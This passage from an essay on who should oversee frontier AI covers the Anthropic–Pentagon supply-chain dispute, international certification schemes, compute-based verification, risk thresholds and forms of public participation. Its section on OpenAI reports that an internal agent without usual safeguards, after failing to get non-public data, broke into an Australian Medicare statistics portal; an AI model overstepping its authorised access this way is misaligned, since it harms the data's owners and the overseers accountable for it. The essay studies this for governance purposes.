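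So high a standard is difficult to meet because no global electorate exists. Applied strictly, it would also count against nuclear inspection, which many people would not want to give up. Buchanan and Keohane's standard, based on the continuing consent of democratic states, is easier to meet. It still rules out a lab as the final judge of its own conduct, because no democratic state has consented to that.

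### When the government is also the customer

All this assumes that the state is independent of the lab, but in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the state was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on a model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

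The Pentagon also had practical complaints. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a version for national security work but kept its two limits. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

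Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and the results differed.

| | San Francisco, August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

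Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. The Washington appeals court didn't think Anthropic's motives mattered. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the statute treated a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

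The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The rest of the federal government can still buy them. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

A customer needs very little justification for refusing to buy something. If the Pentagon had let the contract end, Anthropic could hardly have called that illegitimate. Telling other companies what they may use needs more justification, because it relies on a public power that ordinary customers don't have. Anthropic could at least make the government defend its use of that power in court, which would have been much harder with the export directive in June, but it took seven months to get the appeals court's answer.

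It is harder to say who should decide what the armed forces may do with a model. The Pentagon's supporters can say that voters elected a president and a Congress, and that no company should be able to veto lawful military operations. Anthropic can answer that a seller may decline a particular job, and that existing law may permit surveillance that Congress did not foresee. Congress could settle much of this by passing a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until it does, the limits on how the state uses models depend partly on contract terms that a company wrote and could abandon.

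Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) argues from the dispute that neither Anthropic nor the government can be trusted as the overseer. The article, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, notes that Anthropic weakened the central commitment in its safety policy in February, while people were praising it for resisting the government. The US military had also already used Anthropic's model in operations in Venezuela and Iran. The article proposes a layer of independent boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils" that would answer only to the public interest.

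The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy has the same weakness as METR's claim to answer to the public. These bodies would need to answer to an actual institution, probably a legislature or a court.

Governments are also investors. The sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic, and an Abu Dhabi state fund has invested in OpenAI. In 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A government with a similar stake in a lab would lose money when its own regulator delayed a model. Putting the shares in a fund that the regulator doesn't control would help a little, but the same ministers might still influence both the fund and the regulator.

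A state that builds its own models has the most serious conflict of interest. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project with companies. He thinks this could be more legitimate and secure than leaving this to large technology companies or a single state. The governments might watch one another, but each would also want the project to succeed.

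The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. A state AI project would need a similar separation, with testers outside the department that runs it. The testers would also need security clearances, since much of the work would be secret.

### OpenAI's agent in an Australian government portal

The people a lab harms may live under a government that has no say in how the lab is run. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national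 health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
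| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the cyber-security coordinator know | 92 |
| 24 September | The government publishes terms for a rapid review | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney | 109 |

OpenAI sent its notice to an address the public uses for security tips. Nobody at Services Australia read it for almost 36 hours, and it then took another week to reach the prime minister's office. So the Australian government caused some of the delay, but much less than OpenAI did.

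A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, the notice would have arrived around 15 August, nearly four weeks sooner. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, because OpenAI discovered it only by searching old records. A duty to monitor agents as they work would have addressed the longer delay between the breach and its discovery.

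OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Sam Altman declined to attend the Australian inquiry's hearing in Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew in and apologised. He said OpenAI should have told the affected parties much sooner, but had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

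The inquiry gave Australians a public explanation, which no American institution owed them. But that explanation depended on OpenAI's willingness to appear. An Australian committee can't compel a witness in San Francisco, so Altman could decline without legal penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. They also acknowledged that, for now, they decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

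The rapid review covered some of these gaps. Its *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, included what AI companies should have to report and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations, though it hasn't published the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for reporting incidents late or refusing independent checks of their models. The government is also considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. A bill is due in 2027.

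If a foreign intelligence service had broken into the portal, Australia could have expelled diplomats, but its courts would probably have had to respect the other state's immunity. OpenAI has no such immunity, so Australia could fine or prosecute it if the law covered what its agent did. The federal police said they hadn't opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Australia's power over OpenAI still has limits. Most of the evidence and the people are in the United States, and the American government may resent foreign penalties on its companies. Australia also has reason not to punish the labs very hard, because it hopes to attract their investment and some of its security agencies want frontier models trained in the country to gain "access and influence".

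### Certifying countries instead of labs

If each country wrote its own rules after an incident there, a lab might face dozens of different regimes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the twenty jurisdictions address broadly the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen use a written description or the type of content a model produces. Only the European Union and Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold.

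Trager and colleagues propose to deal with this by copying aviation regulation. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own labs. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could reliably enforce them. One possible standard would require licences for companies that train large models, for each model above a computing threshold, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

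Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from countries that failed certification, and might also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries should have to impose these restrictions to be certified themselves. International sanctions usually fail because each country hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. Here the sanctions would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. But if an important market left, others might follow and the agreement could collapse.

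A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Countries with leading labs would keep foreigners out of those labs. Keeping them out matters because an inspector can learn valuable secrets. Trager and colleagues cite evidence that some states used the IAEA to acquire nuclear technology.

The plan has a good claim to legitimacy in one respect, because each lab would answer to a regulator that its own country's voters could influence, and the international body would need no powers over companies. Australians would rely on a foreign government's obligation instead of a foreign company's goodwill. They still couldn't vote for the American regulator, but if it failed to meet a standard, their government could point to the failure and act on it.

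The country most likely to need disciplining is also the hardest to exclude. The FAA can restrict Mexican airlines without grounding American ones. But if the United States failed its AI audit, Australia would have to cut off models that many of its own businesses use. An honest audit might well fail the United States today, since Congress has passed no law that licenses frontier AI. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI. They accept that giving powerful members more influence can make an organisation less fair and legitimate, but think those countries might otherwise refuse to join.

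The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence work. This exclusion is practical, since arms control is slow and often fails. But it means a government could avoid certification for its most dangerous project by taking it over from a company.

### Counting plutonium and testing models

Nuclear inspectors can compare how much material a plant should have with how much it actually has, but AI evaluators can't do an equivalent check. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 180. It should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 512, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

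Even a shortfall of 8 kilograms or more isn't proof of theft. If the final measurement typically has an error of 1 per cent, or about 5 kilograms, a shortfall that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. But they know what they are looking for, how much of it matters and how uncertain their measurements are.

A model's abilities can't be counted in this way. Someone who steals a model takes a copy, so nothing goes missing from the inventory. If an evaluator asks a model for help with a cyber-attack and gets a poor answer, the model may be unable to help, or the evaluator may have asked badly. Another user might succeed with better tools or more training. Belfield points out that developers themselves often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it.

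Computing power is easier to count, so he and many legislators use it as a substitute. The chips are expensive, only a few companies make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law in about 29 days, while 1,000 would need almost eight years. An inspector who knew how many chips a country had and where they were could rule out a secret training run of that size.

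Computing power becomes a less reliable measure of danger as methods improve. About eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb in any year. But if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a developer could reach that ability after three years with an eighth of the original amount, well below a threshold that legislators had left unchanged. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if such improvements, or training spread across many sites, broke the link between computing power and ability.

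An international agency could verify chips much as the IAEA verifies plutonium, and audit national regulators as ICAO does. Neither would show whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon. To find out, the agency would have to rely on a national regulator's tests or get access to the model itself, and the countries with the leading labs have the most reason to refuse that access.

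## What is lost without public participation, and can anything replace it?

An inspector with full access to a model could report how dangerous it is, but somebody would still have to decide how much danger other people should live with. At present, those people have no direct part in that decision.

### Same facts, different answers

Suppose a model would save one life a year through better medical advice, but experts estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that it causes an accident killing 1,000 people. Anna and Ben both accept these figures. Anna would release the model because on average it would save more people than it would kill, one a year against 0.1 (1,000 ÷ 10,000). Ben would not release it because he rejects any yearly risk of catastrophe above 1 in 100,000, and this risk is ten times higher.

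Anna and Ben both have the arithmetic right. Anna can say that Ben would let someone die every year to prevent an accident that will probably never happen. Ben can reply that 1,000 deaths at once do more damage than 1,000 separate deaths, because they can destroy a whole community. He can add that the accident's victims may not be the patients who benefited.

| Experts' estimate of the yearly risk | Expected deaths a year | Anna | Ben |
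|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | Release | Refuse |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.005 | Release | Release |

Anna would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, and Ben would accept one of up to 1 in 100,000. An expert can settle their disagreement by showing that the risk is outside that range, or by finding a safeguard that lowers it to Ben's limit. If the risk stays within the range, more evidence won't help, because Anna and Ben don't disagree about the evidence.

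Even with Ben's limit, an overseer must still choose whether to apply it to each model separately or to all models combined, which looks like a technical choice. If the overseer applied it separately and 50 models each reached it, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the risk Ben refused.

Governments with much the same engineering knowledge have set very different limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. A long-standing Dutch guideline for hazardous sites set the limit for 50 deaths at about 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times lower. The two limits aren't fully comparable, because British operators must also reduce the risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable, but technical knowledge can't explain a gap that large.

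The obvious objection to letting the public choose a risk limit is that most people would be bad at it. In an American survey from the early 1990s, separate groups said how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People who barely respond to a hundredfold difference in birds may not respond sensibly to the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Evaluators also make too many small judgements, such as when to stop testing, to put each one to a vote.

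This is a good argument for letting experts apply a limit and giving citizens time and help before they choose one. It is a weak argument for letting experts choose the limit because, as Estlund pointed out, knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to decide for others. Legislators may be no better with small numbers, but voters can remove them.

### Harms that experts don't bear

In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the British government restricted the sale of sheep there. Its scientists expected the problem to pass in about three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, explained that the scientists had based their prediction on how caesium behaves in clay, while the hills were mostly acidic peat, where plants keep absorbing it. The farmers warned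 that an experiment on penned sheep would fail because hill sheep do badly in pens. The scientists went ahead anyway, then later abandoned the experiment.

The farmers couldn't have measured the caesium themselves. But they knew things the scientists needed to know, and they had a strong motive to notice mistakes because their income was at stake.

People outside the labs may also notice harms that AI experts leave out. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. OpenAI's idea of frontier safety covers cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and self-improving AI, but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. Khan thinks this choice is defensible, because the risks it covers are the catastrophic ones, but also convenient for the companies that make the models.

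Americans seem to worry about both kinds of harm. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. The evaluators inside the labs look for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, which addresses the worry about control but not the worry about jobs, such as that of a truck driver who told a reporter he feared losing his.

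Opening the process to everyone can also let organised interests take it over. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. New York's Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student who opposed repeal had sent 7.7 million.

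In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers got their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The experts did need to know what the labs could realistically do, and the labs didn't get everything they wanted, since Meta refused to sign. Still, a charity that can spare one person for a few evenings can't take part as fully as a company whose staff follow the drafting full-time.

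That complaint is a reason to fund affected groups' participation and give them their own meetings. It is a poor reason to consult nobody, because the labs would still have their private meetings while everyone else would have no access. Khan similarly argues that the most technically capable company involved can always influence an agency that keeps updating its standards, and that an open comment process is one of the few limits on that influence.

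### Lafont's objection to blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont would object to rule by experts even if they made excellent decisions and took everyone into account. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that people govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, endorse the rules they have to obey. For that, they need somebody to justify the rules to them and some way to change a rule when the justification fails. If experts decide among themselves, they may convince one another, but nobody else's beliefs change, so citizens have to defer blindly. *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont's reply to Thomas Christiano, treats the absence of blind deference as a minimum condition of democratic self-government.

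Her argument also has a practical side. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* explains that the people who need to hear the case for a policy are those who must comply with it. If an overseer withdrew a popular model and nobody outside the agency understood why, users would look for a copy elsewhere, and a presidential candidate could win votes by promising to bring it back.

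It is hard to object to all deference to experts, because everybody defers to them about nearly everything, from bridges to antibiotics. Lafont (2020) doesn't deny this, but *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. Citizens who rely on an evaluator for the facts about a model can still govern themselves, provided they keep some influence over the legal response to those facts.

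Her ideal of endorsement is harder to defend. In a country of any size, some people will reject any given rule about AI, so a law that needed everyone's endorsement could never pass. A weaker version would require only that each person can get reasons for a rule and has a real chance to contest it. An institution could meet that standard, which is close to Pettit's test of non-domination.

Urgency is the strongest reason to leave a particular decision to officials, but it doesn't apply to the rules they act under, because legislators and citizens can debate those for months beforehand.

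Security can justify withholding some evidence, but not hiding the acceptable level of risk. Officials can often explain a secret decision afterwards. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people accepted the process behind a decision more readily when they could see the reasoning, and that a careful explanation after a closed meeting could be enough. Full openness did better only if the discussion came close to the democratic ideal of respectful, rational argument. This supports holding some meetings in secret and explaining the decisions later, but Lafont could still ask what citizens can do if they find the explanation unconvincing.

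### Do people accept decisions made without them?

The political scientists Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson tested this directly in a field experiment, published in 2012, on which ways of making decisions people find most legitimate. Their 2016 paper with the psychologist Torun Lindholm, *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, reports 27 experiments in Sweden and a further check on a national sample.

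In most of these experiments, people read about a decision, such as whether their town should ban religious symbols in schools, and said which outcome they wanted. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision and usually also what was decided, then asked people how willing they were to accept it. In the field experiments, the researchers gave school classes an average of $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a celebration.

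In the table, acceptance runs from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.10 is a tenth of the scale. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Decision | Participants | Procedures compared | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious symbols | 312 adult travellers in Gothenburg | Referendum or experts | 0.10* | 0.40* |
| Class money | 202 students | Direct vote or experts | 0.04 | 0.18* |
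| Class money, decided by experts | 118 students | Discussion first or none | 0.02 | 0.18* |
| Local ban on begging | 1,001 Swedish adults | Referendum or elected council | 0.02 | 0.42* |

Eight of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts. On a simple average, voting raised acceptance by 0.06 and getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.34. People rated the vote as significantly fairer in seven of the eight, but were significantly more willing to accept the result in only three. It rarely made any difference whether experts or elected representatives decided.

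This weakens the hope that a vote or a consultation would reconcile a lab's customers to losing a model. However, most participants were teenagers deciding about small sums or school rules, and nobody's life was at stake. Esaiasson and his co-authors also think that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years, an effect that a single experiment can't detect. In separate work, Esaiasson found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, though people who disliked the decision were reluctant to believe that anyone had listened.

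Another experiment found a clearer wish for democratic control. *Why it's not just about the outcome* (Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, 2018) describes a survey of 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Each person chose three times between two imaginary commissions that would plan a new underground line. The commissions varied at random in who sat on them, how open they were, how far they exceeded their budget and how much power they had.

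Respondents cared most about the budget. They were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overspent by up to 10 per cent than one that overspent by 20 to 30 per cent. They also preferred directly elected members to independent experts, though this effect was smaller. It grew when the commission could carry out its decisions without anyone else's approval, so respondents apparently shared Scharpf's view that a body with more power needs a better justification. The effect didn't grow when the commission performed badly, so poor performance wasn't the only reason people wanted a say.

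The studies can be reconciled because the Swedish participants reacted to one decision after they knew the result, while Strebel's respondents chose an institution before it had decided anything. People can want control over an institution and still judge each of its decisions mainly by whether they like the outcome.

All these experiments measure perceived legitimacy. If people accept a decision mostly because it suits them, a secret committee that pleased the majority would score higher than a lawful parliament that raised taxes, but the scores would not show which of them had the right to decide. Surveys are more useful for predicting whether people will cooperate with an overseer, which is also important in practice.

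### What Americans say about who should oversee AI

Most American voters want more regulation of AI, but they disagree about who should provide it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 per cent of respondents said the government had done too little, as did 53 per cent of Republicans. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Fox News) reports that in December 2025, 28 per cent of registered voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. Only 11 per cent chose the president, who controls the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, and would control the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act.

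A differently worded question gave a different impression in May 2026. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 54 per cent said the industry should bear a great deal of responsibility, 51 per cent said the federal government should and 39 per cent said the states should. People could assign responsibility to more than one of them, and many did. Saying that a company is responsible for safety may also mean that it should pay for accidents, not that it should regulate itself. The December poll didn't offer an independent expert agency or a panel of citizens as options, so it provides no evidence for or against either.

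Lau and colleagues think that in the November 2026 elections, voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. They report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of incidents.

The exit polls are mostly about data centres. Twenty-three per cent of voters told NBC that data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports similar results, and adds that most voters think AI does more harm than good. But in an October poll before the election, only 44 per cent of voters said AI itself was very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of sixteen issues (Pew Research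 Center, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). In another poll that month, about 4 in 10 wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, half as many as said the same of the cost of living (Boston 25 News, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

Some voters have decided questions about AI directly. They approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, including a ban on building them in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). This is public participation in the full sense, and the results bind companies.

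Opposition to data centres is much weaker evidence about how people would vote on the models themselves. In a survey of 1,000 adults that Talking Points Memo describes, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their own community. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their bills. Just 13 per cent mentioned distrust of AI or its industry. A data centre is also a fairly easy subject for a referendum, since people can see it, hear it and compare their electricity bills before and after. Nobody in Ohio could vote on how OpenAI tests its agents, and a lab that can't build a data centre there can build one in another state.

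The election therefore gives the new Congress good reason to act on AI. But nobody asked voters whether they prefer a licensed private verifier, a federal agency or a judge, so Congress can't infer their preference from the result.

### What could replace direct participation?

Six arrangements could give the public some influence without a referendum on every model. They differ greatly in the power they provide.

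| Arrangement | Power it gives the public | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period | Officials must consider objections, and a court may overturn a rule if they don't | The agency |
| Lay members | A vote on each decision | The board they sit on |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually only a recommendation | Legislators, or voters in a referendum |
| Public advocate | Someone who can see the evidence and argue against the overseer | The overseer or a court |
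| Petition and appeal | An answer, and sometimes a review by a judge | The agency, then a court |
| Legislative renewal | A fixed date when elected representatives must vote again | The legislature |

A comment period is easy to hold, but its value depends on whether officials must respond. American agencies have to answer the important objections to a proposed rule, and courts sometimes strike a rule down because an agency failed to do so. Members of Congress have no such duty. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft AI bill in June, they asked for public feedback, and groups including Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, attacked its restrictions on state laws. By November Trahan had agreed to let stronger state laws remain in force. The critics got much of what they wanted, though their party's election victory may have helped them more than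 their comments did.

Unlike people who submit public comments, lay members of a board have a vote. The governing council of Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has six doctors and six lay members. An AI safety board could reserve seats in the same way, and secrecy is no reason to exclude lay members, because they can get security clearance. They would still depend on the board's experts to explain the evidence. A government could also avoid dissent by appointing lay members who never disagreed, so somebody other than the agency should choose them, perhaps by lottery.

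A citizens' assembly takes the lottery further. Organisers choose perhaps a hundred people at random, let them question experts over several weekends, then ask them for a recommendation. This suits the question that divided Anna and Ben, because it gives people time to understand what a 1 in 10,000 risk means before they say whether they would accept it.

What happens to citizens' proposals depends on what officials promise beforehand. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens to propose a new voting system, after promising to hold a referendum on the result. Nearly 58 per cent of voters supported the proposal, just short of the 60 per cent it needed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

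A company that consults the public has even more freedom to ignore the answer. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its Claude models. It trained an experimental model on the results, and later used one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3. The effect was real but small, and Anthropic chose which principle to adopt. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that a company running such a project can keep anything that threatens its business off the agenda.

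Lafont objects to assemblies that make binding decisions, for a different reason. If 100 randomly chosen people set a risk limit, millions of others would have to defer to them as blindly as to experts. She does not object to an assembly that informs everyone else's debate. A sensible design would have an assembly recommend a risk limit and require the legislature to vote on it within six months. Elected representatives would still decide, but they could not avoid the question by leaving it to a testing company.

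A public advocate is most useful where the evidence is secret. The US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance used to hear only from the government. Since 2015 it has generally had to appoint an outside adviser, often a lawyer with security clearance, when a case raises a new or significant question. A similar adviser could see the criteria in the government's secret testing framework and argue that they were too weak, or that officials were using them to punish a lab. But the public doesn't have a single opinion. Anna and Ben would want their advocate to say opposite things, so a statute would have to define the advocate's job, such as making the best case against whatever the overseer proposes.

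Rights of petition and appeal let people start a challenge that officials would rather avoid. In 1999, nineteen private organisations petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that its reasons for refusing were legally inadequate, and the agency had to reconsider. Lafont values courts partly because they let one person with a good objection force everyone else to answer it. A similar right would let Hugging Face, or a group of cyber-defenders who had lost access to a model, demand a decision from an AI overseer and then challenge it in court.

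But the petitioners in that case needed lawyers and scientists, and they waited more than seven years, far longer than any frontier model stays on the market. Cohen and Suzor argue that people can contest decisions about AI only if they can organise, power is divided so that somebody can rule against the company, and they have information the company doesn't control. Without these conditions, a right of appeal would mostly benefit the labs, which already have enough lawyers.

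Legislative renewal applies to the whole institution rather than to single decisions. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have let its restrictions on state laws expire after three years. Trahan told Hendrix that this was a "forcing function". She wanted to avoid repeating what happened with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, because Congress never had to re-examine it. Legislators could also set an expiry date for an overseer's powers or for the risk limit, so that each new Congress had to defend the limit.

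Renewal can become a formality, as it largely has for the yearly notices that keep US national emergencies in force. Requiring renewal can also help the labs, because opponents of an overseer can end it just by preventing a vote. The safest choice is probably to set different expiry rules for different powers. If Congress failed to act, the power to stop a model, which is the most open to abuse, could lapse while the duty to report incidents continued.
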